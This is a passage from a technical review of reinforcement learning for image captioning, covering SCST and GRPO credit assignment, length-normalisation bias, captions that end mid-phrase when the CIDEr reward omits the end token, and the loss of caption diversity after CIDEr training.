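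Sampling in groups also affects the beginning and end of a caption differently. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that when several samples start with the same words, those words in effect receive the average reward of those samples. If three of five captions begin "a man", then "man" receives the average of three rewards. If all five begin with "a", the advantages add up to zero, so the updates to the probability of "a" cancel. The same is true of Luo's baseline. By the end of the caption, the samples have usually diverged, so each last word receives the reward of a single caption, including the noise from its other words.

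### Giving each word its own credit

Rennie and colleagues also tried a baseline that changes from word to word, which they call time-dependent SCST. For each position, the method keeps the sampled words before it, completes the caption greedily, and uses that caption's score as the baseline.

In the example with the wrong noun, this corrects the sign of that noun's credit. The first nine words are right, and greedy decoding would add the right noun and score 10. The sample scored 8.1, so the wrong noun gets a credit of −1.9 instead of +0.9. The fifth word still gets only +0.9, because its credit includes the later mistake. This baseline removes the noise from earlier words but not from later ones, so in principle it should help most near the end of a caption. But Rennie and colleagues saw no significant gain from it on COCO. A variant that also replaced part of the sampled ending with greedy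 words did no better.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Self-critical n-step Training for Image Captioning*, had more success with a related design that credits each word with the change in expected score when it is added to the caption. This works because adding a word has only one possible result and the reward comes only at the end, so the caption's value before a word equals its value just after the previous word. With greedy completions, the fifth word in the example raises the expected score from 7.2 to 10 and receives a credit of +2.8, while the wrong noun lowers it to 8.1 and receives −1.9. The other words get zero. The credits add up to 0.9, the advantage SCST would have given to every word.

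Because estimates from completions are noisy, Gao and colleagues also let blocks of two or four neighbouring words share their credit. If the block is the whole caption and the completions are greedy, the method becomes SCST. All the versions in their comparison started from the same cross-entropy model, which scored 102.1 on CIDEr:

| Credit | How the expected score is estimated | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
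| Whole caption (SCST) | Greedy caption | 112.7 |
| Blocks of four words | Greedy completion | 114.5 |
| Blocks of two words | Greedy completion | 114.6 |
| Each word | Greedy completion | 115.1 |
| Each word | Average of five sampled completions | 115.4 |

Gao and colleagues argue that blocks of two or four words give the best balance when the completions are greedy, but credit for each word did slightly better on CIDEr, the score they were optimising. The finer versions differ by less than a point, which is too little to rank them with confidence. They beat SCST by two to three points, a larger gain than Luo's baseline brought on most models.

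Using the model before reinforcement learning, they also ran 100 completions for each word choice and plotted the average size and variance of the credit at each of 16 positions. They used the plots to compare block lengths, though, and did not discuss differences between early and late words. They counted the end token only when calculating the last credit in a caption, so all of its effect on the score goes to the words in the final step.

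In *Vocabulary-Wide Credit Assignment for Training Image Captioning Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues also assign credit to words that the model did not choose. At each position, they swap in every word in the vocabulary and estimate how the score would change. Generating a new ending for every swap would take about 110 days per pass through the training set, so they leave the later words unchanged.

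The method also saves time by updating only the n-grams that end at the replaced word. The full score counts up to ten n-grams for a word in the middle, but this shortcut counts one for the first word, two for the second, three for the third and four for each later word. With the equal weights of the earlier example, the first word is worth about 0.25 points and every word from the fourth to the last about 1.2, so words in the middle lose their advantage over those at the end. The method also keeps the later words fixed, so it ignores the influence on them that makes early words important.

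Adding this credit to SCST still raised CIDEr-D, from 121.9 to 125.0 on Up-Down and from 132.0 to 132.4 on the strongest model tested. Without SCST, the credit gave 98.9, below the 109.0 from cross-entropy training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that it depends too much on neighbouring words and too little on the sentence as a whole. They did not measure the gain by position, but they did count truncated endings, which became much more common when the training score left out the end token.

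Neither of these results shows whether the improvement comes from better credit assignment or from more computation. For a ten-word caption, SCST generates ten extra words for its greedy baseline. Crediting each word separately takes about 55 extra words with one greedy completion per position, or 275 with five sampled completions per position. Gao and colleagues compare the methods after equal numbers of training steps, which doesn't adjust for this difference.

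In language models, this difference can reverse the result. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each solution to a mathematics problem at five points and estimated the chance of success at each point from four sampled continuations. After equal numbers of updates, the model trained with this finer credit was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO. But the continuations made up 91% of all the text generated, and the model with finer credit was 14.3 points less accurate when both generated equal amounts of text and 7.8 points less accurate with equal training time. Captions are far shorter, so the comparison may differ for them, but Luo's baseline is a sensible first choice for a captioning team short of computing time.

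Weighting tokens by their position takes less compute. Deng and colleagues increased the size of the advantage towards the end of each answer during part of training. Average accuracy on mathematics tests rose from 44.2% to 45.5% for one model and from 51.6% to 53.7% for another, and in a separate comparison the bonus worked better on late tokens than on early ones. This is compatible with their finding that late tokens hardly affect the outcome, because extra weight could help a weak signal. *GRPO-λ* (2025) tried weights that shrink towards the start of an answer and others that treat early and late tokens as equally important, and reports that every combination beat plain GRPO. Because such different weightings all helped, the gains are poor evidence about which positions need more credit.

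### Dividing the credit by length

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, as SCST does. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem and notes that if one good step in the middle makes an answer succeed, training reinforces irrelevant filler as much as that step. The usual version of GRPO divides each answer's total by its number of tokens, so the credit per token also depends on length.

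Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that this division biases the updates. Among answers with a positive advantage, tokens in short ones get a bigger push, so training favours shorter correct answers. Among answers with a negative advantage, tokens in long ones get a smaller penalty, so training favours longer answers among the wrong ones. The paper argues that this bias caused some of the growth in answer length during training, which researchers had often taken as a sign of better reasoning.

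Dr. GRPO, the corrected method from Liu, Chen and colleagues, drops the division by length and by the standard deviation. In their experiments on mathematics problems, answers under ordinary GRPO kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. Liu, Chen and colleagues also checked five open-source programs for PPO, an earlier algorithm, and found that all five divided by length even though PPO's formula does not. Anyone training a captioner with a borrowed program should therefore check the loss in the code as well as the formula.

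Human captions on COCO vary much less in length than answers to mathematics problems, so the bias should be milder in captioning. Each word in an eight-word caption would get one and a half times as much weight in the update as a word in a twelve-word caption with the same advantage. If short captions score above average, the model would learn to stop sooner, because the end token also gets the larger weight.

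*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a similar effect in a vision model that lists the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to have a positive advantage, so dividing by length pushed the model towards listing fewer objects. The project used Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor instead.

Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters elsewhere. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers it minor in GRPO, where good and bad answers roughly balance in each step, and more serious in a later variant, GSPO. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer answers when it used both correct and incorrect examples than with correct ones alone, which fits Liu, Chen and colleagues' explanation. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers tended to be longer than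 correct ones under GRPO in one small model, though hard questions could also cause that.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), Dr. GRPO reduces the bias but makes the gradients noisier. Another common method averages over all the tokens in the group, so that every token counts equally. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gives more influence to either the above-average or the below-average answers, whichever are longer. If the below-average captions in a group had twelve words each and the above-average ones had nine, the penalties would count for a third more than they should.

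Huang and colleagues propose averaging over the tokens of good and bad answers separately, then weighting each average by the number of answers in its group. They tested this on two language models with two training sets each. At the end of training, their method had the highest average accuracy in three of the four comparisons. When they compared the best accuracy reached at any point in training, it ranked first in only two.

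## Finding and preventing captions that stop in mid-phrase

A captioner that writes from left to right can stop after any word, but it has no similar choice about where to start. If the reward leaves out the end token, no part of the score depends on whether the caption stopped at the end of a phrase, and models trained on such a reward often stop in the middle of one.

### Measurements of truncated endings

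Rennie and colleagues described the problem in an appendix to the paper that introduced SCST. Fragments such as "with a" and "and a" dominated their gains in score, despite CIDEr-D's length penalty and clipping. They write that counting the end token as a word solved the problem completely, but they do not report how many captions had stopped in mid-phrase.

In *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning*, Phan, Henter and colleagues (2017) found the same fault in captions for short videos. Their model wrote "a woman is talking to a" and "a girl is applying makeup to her". They too began to count the end token, which largely prevented such endings, but they give no rates either.

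Guo and colleagues found that their captioner without attention ended 46.4% of its captions on the COCO validation set with phrases such as "with a", "on a" or "of a". Deleting these endings lowered its CIDEr score from 101.8 to 96.1. The same captioner had scored 89.8 before reinforcement learning with SCST, so the fragments accounted for 5.7 of the 12 points that SCST had added. Their attention model truncated 43.7% of its captions, and the fragments accounted for 4.9 of the 10.6 points it gained.

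BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR also fell after the trimming, so checking the model on another overlap score would not have exposed the problem. Guo and colleagues sent the attention model's captions to the COCO server, and 72.7% of those captions stopped in mid-phrase. The paper doesn't explain why this share was higher. The forty references per picture that the server used for that test can't be the cause, because the model writes its captions before anyone scores them.

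Hu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They trained a Transformer with cross-entropy from four random starts, then trained each of the four with SCST twice, once with the end token in the reward and once without it. Without the token, the share of truncated captions rose during training and levelled off near half. The average CIDEr-D scores were:

| Data | End token counted | End token omitted | End token omitted, fragments removed |
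|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 128.9 | 130.9 | 127.3 |
| Validation set | 126.9 | 129.8 | 126.0 |

In single runs, leaving out the token raised the score by 1.6 to 2.8 points on the test set and by 2.0 to 4.3 on the validation set. The 4.3 is partly chance, since the standard model in that run scored 125.8, the lowest of the four standard models. The four models trained without the token all scored between 129.3 and 130.1.

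The last column, which matters most for judging the captions, shows that models trained without the token have lower scores than the standard ones once the fragments are removed. By CIDEr-D's measure, the rest of their wording had become slightly worse, but the fragments hid this.

### Why a fragment raises the score

*Meta Learning for Image Captioning* (Li, Chen and Liu, 2019) explains the unfinished endings as a way to avoid the length penalty. When a caption is short, the model adds a common phrase, which also matches some of the references. In one example, "a red fire hydrant in the snow with a" scored 257, while a person's caption for the same picture, "a fire hydrant and sign covered in snow", scored 210.

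Matching the reference's length is not enough to raise a caption's score. Adding any two words to a caption that is two words short removes a length penalty of about 5%, but words that match nothing also add unmatched n-grams. With equal weights and no end token, the first eight words of the ten-word reference from the earlier calculation score 8.25. Adding two wrong words lowers the score to 7.61, while adding the two right ones raises it to 10.

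The added words have to match the reference captions to raise the reward, and phrases such as "with a" or "in the" often do. Adding them also does little harm when they don't match. An unmatched "a" adds almost nothing to the length of the caption's vector because its idf weight is close to zero, although the longer n-grams that join it to the preceding words do have some weight.

*Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from captions of sound recordings. The reference is "Paper crackling with female speaking lightly in the background". The caption "Wind blowing lightly followed by a female speaking" gets the first sound wrong and has a CIDEr score of 0.41. Ending it with "and in the" adds no information but raises CIDEr to 0.64, BLEU-1 from 0.33 to 0.45, and ROUGE-L from 0.23 to 0.40.

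### Stopping or guessing the last noun

The ten-word example can also show when stopping early scores better than finishing the phrase. Suppose the reference ends in "with a" and a noun, and its first seven words would make a complete caption by themselves. The model has written the first nine words correctly and must now pick a noun or stop. As before, the scorer uses raw counts, every n-gram has the same idf weight, and no n-gram occurs twice.

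If the model stops, all 30 n-grams in its caption match. The similarities for the four lengths are $\sqrt{9/10}$, $\sqrt{8/9}$, $\sqrt{7/8}$ and $\sqrt{6/7}$, which average 0.938. The length factor for one missing word is 0.986, so the caption scores 9.25. The right noun would bring it to 10 and a wrong one to 8.80. If $p$ is the probability that the noun is right, picking one gives the higher average score when

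$$10p + 8.80\,(1-p) > 9.25,$$

which means $p > 0.38$. Below that, captions that stop after "with a" score better on average than captions that continue, and SCST makes the end token more probable at that point. Many nouns could follow "a clock tower with a", so a captioner may well be less than 38% sure of any of them.

Counting the end token changes this, because the nine-word caption then contains three n-grams that the reference doesn't: "a" followed by the end token, and the two longer n-grams that end the same way. Stopping early scores 8.44 and a wrong noun scores 8.09, so picking a noun gives a higher average score if it has more than an 18% chance of being right. If the end token's own idf weight is set to zero, the threshold is 19%.

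These thresholds depend on equal weights. If every n-gram that contains the noun has twice the weight of the others, and a wrong noun is as rare as the right one, the threshold is 41% without the end token and 32% with it. Counting the token would then help less.

Unequal weights also make the end token more effective. People hardly ever end a caption with "a", so "a" followed by the end token may occur in no reference, and n-grams containing that pair would then get the largest possible idf weight. Suppose this weight is twice that of ordinary n-grams, as in the earlier example of rare wrong words. The truncated caption then scores 7.54 instead of 8.44, which is below the 8.09 for a wrong noun. Even a random noun would score better than stopping, as long as it forms phrases that occur elsewhere in the references. This may be why the token worked so well for Rennie and colleagues, even though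 the equal-weight calculation still rewards stopping early to some extent.

None of this explains why a model would start the phrase "with a" instead of stopping after the seventh word. Against the ten-word reference alone, the short caption scores worst because it misses three words. But pictures have several references, and some people will have left out the last phrase. The next table adds a second reference containing only the first seven words. Its last two columns average the scores over both references, again with equal weights.

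| Caption | Ten-word reference, no end token | Ten-word reference, with end token | Both references, no end token | Both references, with end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the seventh word | 7.06 | 6.36 | 8.53 | 8.18 |
| Stops after "with a" | 9.25 | 8.44 | 8.66 | 7.82 |
| Continues with the right noun | 10.00 | 10.00 | 8.53 | 8.18 |
| Continues with a wrong noun | 8.80 | 8.09 | 7.93 | 7.23 |

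Without the end token, the fragment scores highest against both references, even higher than the caption with the right noun. It shares long runs of words with both references, and its length is between theirs. With the token, it scores lower than either complete caption, because each of those matches one of the references through to the end.

Real captions match their references far less closely than in this calculation, which nobody appears to have tested on a trained captioner. It may explain why Hu and colleagues found fragments on only half of the captions. They observe that the model adds them by some criterion that is hard to predict. If the calculation is right, truncated captions should be more common where the model's probabilities are spread over many possible nouns. Researchers could check this by recording those probabilities.

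Fragments don't give the highest reward on every picture. In an example from Li and colleagues, one of their models described a bathroom as "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink and a" and scored 1.87 on the sum of CIDEr and SPICE. Another model wrote the same words followed by "shower", which all five references mention, and scored 2.46.

### Checking a trained captioner

The quickest check is to count how often each word comes last in the captions the model writes for the test pictures. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, 89.8% of the truncated captions ended in "a", so that word would be at the top of the list. Reading a few captions is less reliable. If half of them are truncated, four captions picked at random will all be complete one time in sixteen. The examples in a paper are a weaker check still, because they are seldom picked at random.

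Some captioning papers report a "bad ending rate", the share of captions whose last word is on a list of function words, such as articles and prepositions. *Goal-driven text descriptions for images* (2021) uses seventeen: the three articles, the verb forms "am", "is" and "are", and eleven prepositions such as "with", "of" and "near". It leaves out "and", which Hu and colleagues include. Neither list would catch "applying makeup to her". Captions that end in "on" can be false alarms, since "a man with a hat on" is good English, although the ones Hu and colleagues found were more like "a beach with a surfboard on".

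The natural baseline for the rate of unfinished captions is the same model's rate before reinforcement learning. *Controlling Length in Image Captioning* (Luo and Shakhnarovich, 2020) reports 0.1% for a captioner trained only with cross-entropy, which would be about five captions in COCO's usual test set of 5,000. If the rate is already high before reinforcement learning, the reward isn't the cause.

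Decoding can cause truncated endings too. When Luo and Shakhnarovich blocked the end token until the caption reached a requested length, their ordinary captioner often stopped in mid-phrase, even though it had not been trained on CIDEr. This happened less often with a wider beam. A maximum length could also cut captions off in mid-phrase, so it's worth checking whether the truncated captions are all the same length. Luo and Shakhnarovich also built models that took the desired length as an input. Training these with SCST raised CIDEr, but the captions began to end in "with a" or to repeat words, as in "a a".

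A trained detector can find errors that a word list misses. Zhou and colleagues damaged correct audio captions by rule, for instance by adding "and a" to the end, and trained a language model to recognise the damage. In a test on 723 machine-written captions that they had labelled by hand, the model found 76.4% of the faulty captions, and 96.8% of the captions it flagged contained an error. These figures cover several kinds of error, including repeated events and missing verbs, so they don't show how well the model recognises truncated endings alone.

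Zhou and colleagues divide a caption's score by ten when the detector is at least 90% sure of an error. On one of their two test sets, this raised BLEU-1's agreement with people's choices between two captions from 62.4% to 75.3%. *ACES* (2024) lists SPIDEr-FL, a score that uses such a detector, among the current standards in audio captioning. *AVI-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process sound and video together, lowers each caption's score by up to 90% in proportion to the detected probability of an error. Image captioners trained on CIDEr-D would need a detector trained on image captions.

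Once the share of truncated captions is known, removing the fragments and recomputing CIDEr-D shows how much of the score depends on them. The trimming should remove whole phrases, because deleting function words one at a time from "a cat sitting on top of a" leaves "a cat sitting on top", which is still incomplete. Dividing the drop in score by the share of truncated captions gives the average value of a fragment, which is 12 points for the plain model of Guo and colleagues, 11 for their attention model and 7 for the models of Hu and colleagues.

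### Where the program has to count the end token

If these checks find a problem, the place to look is the reward program. The end token can be missing from the references that the program uses to compute the idf weights, from the captions and references that it compares during training, or from both. Hu and colleagues describe the four combinations:

| | idf weights computed with the end token | idf weights computed without it |
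|---|---|---|
| Reward counts the end token | Standard score, no truncated endings | Lower score, truncated endings |
| Reward omits the end token | Lower score, truncated endings | Higher score, truncated endings |

Adding the token to the reward is not enough, because only one combination avoids the problem. If the idf table lacks the token, the released code treats it and every n-gram containing it as occurring in no reference, and gives them all the largest weight. The token then dominates the single-word part of the score, although every finished caption has it. This could explain why the score is lower when the reward includes the token but the table doesn't, but not why truncated endings remain.

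The other mixed combination is harder to explain. Adding an end token to each reference creates new n-grams but doesn't change how many images each of the old ones appears in. If the reward ignores the token, the idf weights it uses should be the same in both columns, and so should the results. Hu and colleagues give no numbers for the mixed combinations, so the difference between the two cells in the bottom row might be due to chance or to some other detail of the programs.

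In the GitHub reward program that accompanies Phan and colleagues' work, the `use_eos` setting controls whether the end token counts. A function converts each caption from a list of word numbers into text. With `use_eos` at 0, the default, it stops just before the end token, and at 1 it includes the first end token and then stops. The program applies this function to the sampled caption, the greedy caption and the references, so it always handles the end token the same way in all three. The idf weights come from a separate program, the CIDEr-D scorer, so users have to check them separately.

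Defaults like this matter because researchers reuse each other's code. Hu and colleagues looked for the code behind 25 captioning papers from 2018 to 2022 and could not find it for five. Of the other 20, twelve counted the token and eight omitted it in both places. All eight papers that omitted it date from 2020 or later, and two of them share a repository. The sample isn't random, so these counts don't give an estimate of how common the omission is across the field.

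If one paper omits the end token in training and another includes it, their scores are hard to compare. Hu and colleagues retrained AoANet, a captioner from 2019, without the token and raised its test score from 127.6 to 131.0. That nearly matches the 131.8 that X-Transformer, from the following year, scored when trained with the token. Omitting the token raised X-Transformer's score too, to 133.5. The scores of successive captioners often differ by no more than these gains.

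Some later papers still don't make clear whether their scores include points for fragments. Liang, for example, describes the reward for the GRPO captioner only as the CIDEr score, so a reader can't tell whether the resulting score of 100.0 includes such points. This doesn't matter for comparing GRPO with SCST if both used the same reward.

### What the repairs cost

Counting the end token in both places is the simplest fix and needs almost no extra computing. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, it lowered the test score by an average of 2.0 points. AoANet's score fell by 3.4 points and X-Transformer's by 1.7. The models had gained these points from fragments, so the captions lose nothing of value, but a researcher who makes the fix will rank lower in a results table than one who doesn't.

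Removing the fragments from finished captions also works and needs no retraining, but it lowers the score more than training with the token does. Hu and colleagues' trimmed captions scored 3.6 points below the untrimmed ones and 1.6 below captions from models trained with the token. Trimming is therefore best for models that can't be retrained.

Guo and colleagues instead restricted which words the model could sample during training. They collected every run of three or four words that occurred at least five times in COCO's training captions. At each step, the model could only pick a word that formed one of these runs with the words just before it, which reduced the choice from more than 9,000 words to 56 on average. The method can only stop captions from ending in "with a" if it treats the end token as a word, because "with a" is very common. A run of "with a" and the end token would then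 be too rare to make the list.

In a second version, a small neural language model trained on the same captions decided which words to allow. It sees the whole caption so far instead of the last two or three words. Both versions eliminated truncated endings:

| Training | CIDEr, plain model | CIDEr, attention model | Truncated endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCST | 101.8 | 105.7 | 46.4% and 43.7% |
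| SCST, fragments removed | 96.1 | 100.8 | none |
| Three-word runs | 95.1 | 100.4 | none |
| Four-word runs | 96.7 | 102.0 | none |
| Neural language model | 99.4 | 105.9 | none |

The three-word version does slightly worse than trimming, and the four-word version does slightly better. The neural version matches the full score of SCST on the attention model without gaining from fragments. On the COCO server, it scores lower than SCST on CIDEr (104.3 against 109.3) but higher on METEOR and ROUGE-L.

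These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the restriction. Guo and colleagues also sampled ten captions per picture and trained only on the best one, which could raise the score by itself. They did not compare their method with counting the end token, the simpler repair that Rennie and colleagues had already described, so there is no evidence that restricting the vocabulary works better.

The neural version also restricts late words much more than early ones. The first word needs a probability of at least 0.005% under the language model, and this threshold doubles with each further word. By the tenth word it is 2.6%, so at most 39 words qualify. This probably reduces the variety of wording near the end of a caption.

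Guo and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to compare captions for 200 test pictures. Each picture came with one caption from the restricted attention model with four-word runs and one from the attention model with ordinary SCST, in random order, and got at least five judgments. The volunteers preferred the restricted model 400 times and ordinary SCST 251 times, and chose "almost same" 349 times. Leaving out the ties, the restricted model won 61% of the comparisons.

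The preference is clear but modest, given that more than 40% of the other model's captions probably broke off in mid-phrase. The volunteers may have forgiven a missing noun if the rest of the caption was right, or the restriction may have made other captions worse. A comparison with trimmed captions would have distinguished between these explanations. The 1,000 judgments are also less informative than 1,000 independent ones, because several people judged the same pair.

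Other repairs change what the reward measures. Li and colleagues, for example, used a mixture of CIDEr and SPICE. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) suppresses the end token for a different purpose, to get longer, more detailed captions.

Hu and colleagues released SacreEOS, a software library that produces a short signature for authors to print next to their results. It is modelled on a similar tool for reporting BLEU scores in machine translation. The signature records whether training counted the end token, which score was used as the reward and with what settings, and how the baseline was computed. Authors can generate it by answering a few questions or by using the library's reward code, which checks its inputs and writes the signature automatically.

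Including a signature doesn't lower a system's score, but it doesn't prevent truncated captions either. The library supports both ways of treating the token, with no recommendation between them, because so many published systems have used each. When authors fill in the answers by hand, readers also have to trust that the authors know what their code does, and some who omitted the token may not have noticed. Publishing the bad ending rate, or all the test set captions, would let readers check the captions themselves.

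## Measuring diversity at each position in the sentence

A captioning model can finish every sentence and still write the same one each time. Shi, Li and Wang (2021), in *Partial Off-policy Learning*, show five captions sampled for one picture from a model trained on CIDEr, and all five read "Two zebras grazing in the grass in a field". Several researchers have measured this loss of diversity for whole captions. To find out whether it is worst near the end of the sentence, we must measure diversity at each position separately.

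### Measures for whole captions

The simplest measure is vocabulary size, the number of different words in all the captions a model writes for a test set. It measures variation across pictures. A model that always gives the same caption for the same picture can still have a large vocabulary, so researchers also sample several captions for each picture and compare them.

*Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning* (Luo and Shakhnarovich, 2020) lists several measures of the diversity of a set of captions. Div-1 is the number of different words in the set divided by the total number of words, and Div-2 counts different pairs of adjacent words instead. Five identical captions of ten different words have a Div-1 of 10/50, or 0.2. mBLEU scores each caption by BLEU against the others in the set, so a high value means low diversity.

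Wang and Chan (2019) object in *Describing like Humans* that mBLEU pools all the other captions and so hides differences between them. The captions "zebras grazing grass", "grazing grass" and "zebras grazing" get an mBLEU of 1.0, the same as three copies of "zebras grazing".

Their own measure, Self-CIDEr, compares captions in pairs. For $m$ captions, it fills an $m \times m$ matrix with the CIDEr similarity of every pair, on a scale from 0 to 1, and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \geq \ldots \geq \lambda_m$ of that matrix. Their square roots are the singular values of the weighted n-gram vectors that CIDEr builds from the captions, and each one shows how much of the set a single pattern of wording accounts for. The diversity is

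$$-\log_m \frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{\lambda_i}}.$$

If all the captions are identical, only one eigenvalue is nonzero, so the fraction is 1 and the diversity is 0. If no two captions share an n-gram, all the eigenvalues are equal and the diversity is 1.

For two captions with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $1+s$ and $1-s$, so it is easy to check what counts as diverse. Wang and Chan compare "a group of people are playing football on a grass covered field" with a version that has "a couple of boys" playing "soccer". They treat the two captions as expressing the same concept, but their similarity is only 0.26, giving a Self-CIDEr of 0.82. The measure therefore heavily rewards rewording, although Wang and Chan mainly wanted to measure differences in content.

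Self-CIDEr also inherits CIDEr's unequal treatment of positions. With the equal weights of the earlier calculation and no end token, two ten-word captions that differ only in a middle word have a similarity of 0.68 and a Self-CIDEr of 0.52. If they differ only in the last word, the similarity is 0.88 and the Self-CIDEr is 0.32. So a model that lost variety only in the last words of its captions could show a rather small drop in Self-CIDEr.

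Wang and Chan checked their measure, Self-CIDEr, against people's ratings of nine sets of captions for each of 100 pictures. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.62, and the simpler mBLEU was nearly as good at 0.59.

All these measures can rise when a model makes mistakes, because errors also add variety. Luo and Shakhnarovich proposed AllSPICE to avoid this. It extends SPICE, which represents captions as graphs of objects, attributes and relations. AllSPICE builds one graph from the whole set of generated captions and compares it with the graph of the references. Repeating a fact leaves the score unchanged, adding a correct new one can raise it, and adding a wrong one lowers it.

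### Diversity after CIDEr training

Wang and Chan generated ten captions for each of COCO's 5,000 standard test images. Captions sampled from an attention model trained with cross-entropy were nearly always completely different from each other, while those from the same kind of model trained with a CIDEr reward were almost always the same. The CIDEr-trained model also used a much smaller vocabulary. The human captions contained more distinct words than any model's, even though there were only half as many of them.

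The cross-entropy samples aren't a good standard either. Many were not fluent or described the wrong thing, and two cross-entropy models scored as more diverse than people on Self-CIDEr.

Wang and Chan then trained models on a mixture of cross-entropy and the CIDEr reward, varying the reward's weight from 0 to 20. Larger weights gave higher CIDEr scores but less diversity, and more of the sampled captions were exact repeats. A weight of 5 gave results closest to human captions on CIDEr and diversity together. The best weight depends on the scale of the reward, so researchers on another project would have to find their own.

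Mixing the two objectives requires retraining, so Luo and Shakhnarovich tested whether different decoding could restore the diversity instead. The main setting is the temperature $T$, which divides each word's logit before the model turns the logits into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely words more likely, and one below 1 makes them less likely. Raising the temperature made the CIDEr-trained model's captions more varied, but at every setting they tried, the trade-off between diversity and accuracy was worse than for the cross-entropy model. They found the same with beam search, a version of beam search designed for diversity, and sampling restricted to the most probable words.

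An invented example shows why temperature can't undo the damage. Suppose a model gives two suitable nouns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and an unsuitable one 0.1. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Changing the temperature never changes how the model ranks the words by probability, and it keeps equal probabilities equal. A temperature of about 6.6 therefore raises both the second suitable noun and the unsuitable one to 0.25, which is more than twice the unsuitable noun's original probability.

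To get several captions per picture, Luo and Shakhnarovich recommend sampling from a cross-entropy model at a low temperature, which is fast and needs no special training. The measures depend strongly on temperature. For one cross-entropy model without attention, raising it from 0.5 to 1 increased Div-1 from 0.37 to 0.59 and the vocabulary from 1,683 to 4,875 words, while METEOR fell from 0.260 to 0.214. Two models' diversity is therefore only comparable at the same temperature. AllSPICE also fell as the number of captions per picture grew, because an extra caption was more likely to add an error than a new fact.

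### Why frequent words become more frequent

Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022), in *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the smaller vocabulary to how training samples captions. After cross-entropy training, a model concentrates its probability on a few words at each step, usually ones that are frequent in the training captions. Reinforcement learning then samples captions from this model and can only reward the words it samples, which are mostly those that were already likely.

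The formula for the expected push on a word's logit, $p(v)(Q(v)-V)$, leads to the same conclusion. Suppose two nouns would each bring the score to 10 points above the average, and the model gives one a probability of 50% and the other 1%. The expected push is 5 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so the more probable noun gets fifty times the push even though both are equally good.

Honda and colleagues sampled five captions for each training picture and ranked COCO's 9,486 words by how often people used them. Captions from a Transformer trained with reinforcement learning were clearly more concentrated on the most frequent words than human captions or samples from a cross-entropy model. In the models trained with reinforcement learning, the five most probable words at a step had 99% of the probability.

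To repair existing models, they fine-tuned only the last layer, which turns the network's internal description into a score for each word. The simple version trains this layer with cross-entropy for one pass through the human captions. The weighted version also multiplies the model's probabilities by those of a frozen copy in the loss. If the frozen copy is already confident of the right word, the loss is close to zero, so training concentrates on words that reinforcement learning had made unlikely. Either version takes about ten minutes on one GPU, compared with about 81 hours for the Transformer's reinforcement learning.

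The next table describes captions generated with a beam size of 5, one for each of 5,000 test pictures. RefCLIPScore uses a neural network to compare each caption with the picture and the references. The last column is the share of captions for which a retrieval program, given the caption, ranked the right picture first.

| Model | Training | Different words | Different captions | CIDEr | RefCLIPScore | Picture found |
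|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | Cross-entropy only | 878 | 3,126 | 109.2 | 80.0 | 21.8% |
| Up-Down | Reinforcement learning | 577 | 3,103 | 122.7 | 80.5 | 21.1% |
| Up-Down | Simple repair | 1,190 | 3,788 | 115.9 | 80.9 | 25.0% |
| Up-Down | Weighted repair | 1,479 | 4,268 | 101.8 | 80.7 | 26.0% |
| Transformer | Cross-entropy only | 935 | 3,599 | 112.2 | 80.9 | 26.5% |
| Transformer | Reinforcement learning | 753 | 3,433 | 127.7 | 81.3 | 26.6% |
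| Transformer | Simple repair | 1,458 | 3,959 | 118.7 | 81.5 | 30.6% |
| Transformer | Weighted repair | 1,776 | 4,274 | 103.1 | 81.2 | 32.5% |

Reinforcement learning reduced Up-Down's vocabulary by a third and the Transformer's by a fifth. The repairs made both vocabularies larger than they were before reinforcement learning and the captions more specific. But the weighted version's CIDEr score fell below that of cross-entropy training alone, so a team that chose its models by CIDEr would reject it. In a test on 50 pictures, however, people rated its captions as more informative than the original Transformer's and about equally correct and fluent.

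Rarer words aren't always better ones. The repaired model sometimes wrote "person", "animal" or "furniture" where the original had "man", "sheep" or "couch".

The success of the repair shows that the missing words were easy to recover, but it doesn't show that sampling alone removed them, since the reward could also be responsible. Wang and Chan found that, with the same kind of sampling, adding a reward for captions from which a program can identify the picture gave a larger vocabulary than CIDEr alone. But in tests by Honda and colleagues, two other rewards for specific captions raised the Transformer's vocabulary only from 753 words to 837 and 876. Sampling and the reward probably both limit vocabulary, with sampling having the larger effect.

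None of these figures shows where in the sentence variety was lost. Honda and colleagues also measured variation across captions of different pictures, so their results provide little direct evidence about how much captions of the same picture vary.

### A measurement by position

The measurement itself is simple. For each test picture, sample perhaps 100 captions at a temperature of 1. At each position, count how often each word occurs and compute the entropy

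$$H_t = -\sum_w p_t(w)\,\log_2 p_t(w),$$

where $p_t(w)$ is the share of captions with word $w$ at position $t$. The entropy is 0 bits if every caption has the same word there, 1 bit if two words are equally common and 3 bits if eight are. The number of distinct words is a useful addition, because it shows whether rare choices have vanished altogether. For COCO's 5,000 test pictures, this takes 500,000 captions, about as many as SCST decodes in two passes through the training set.

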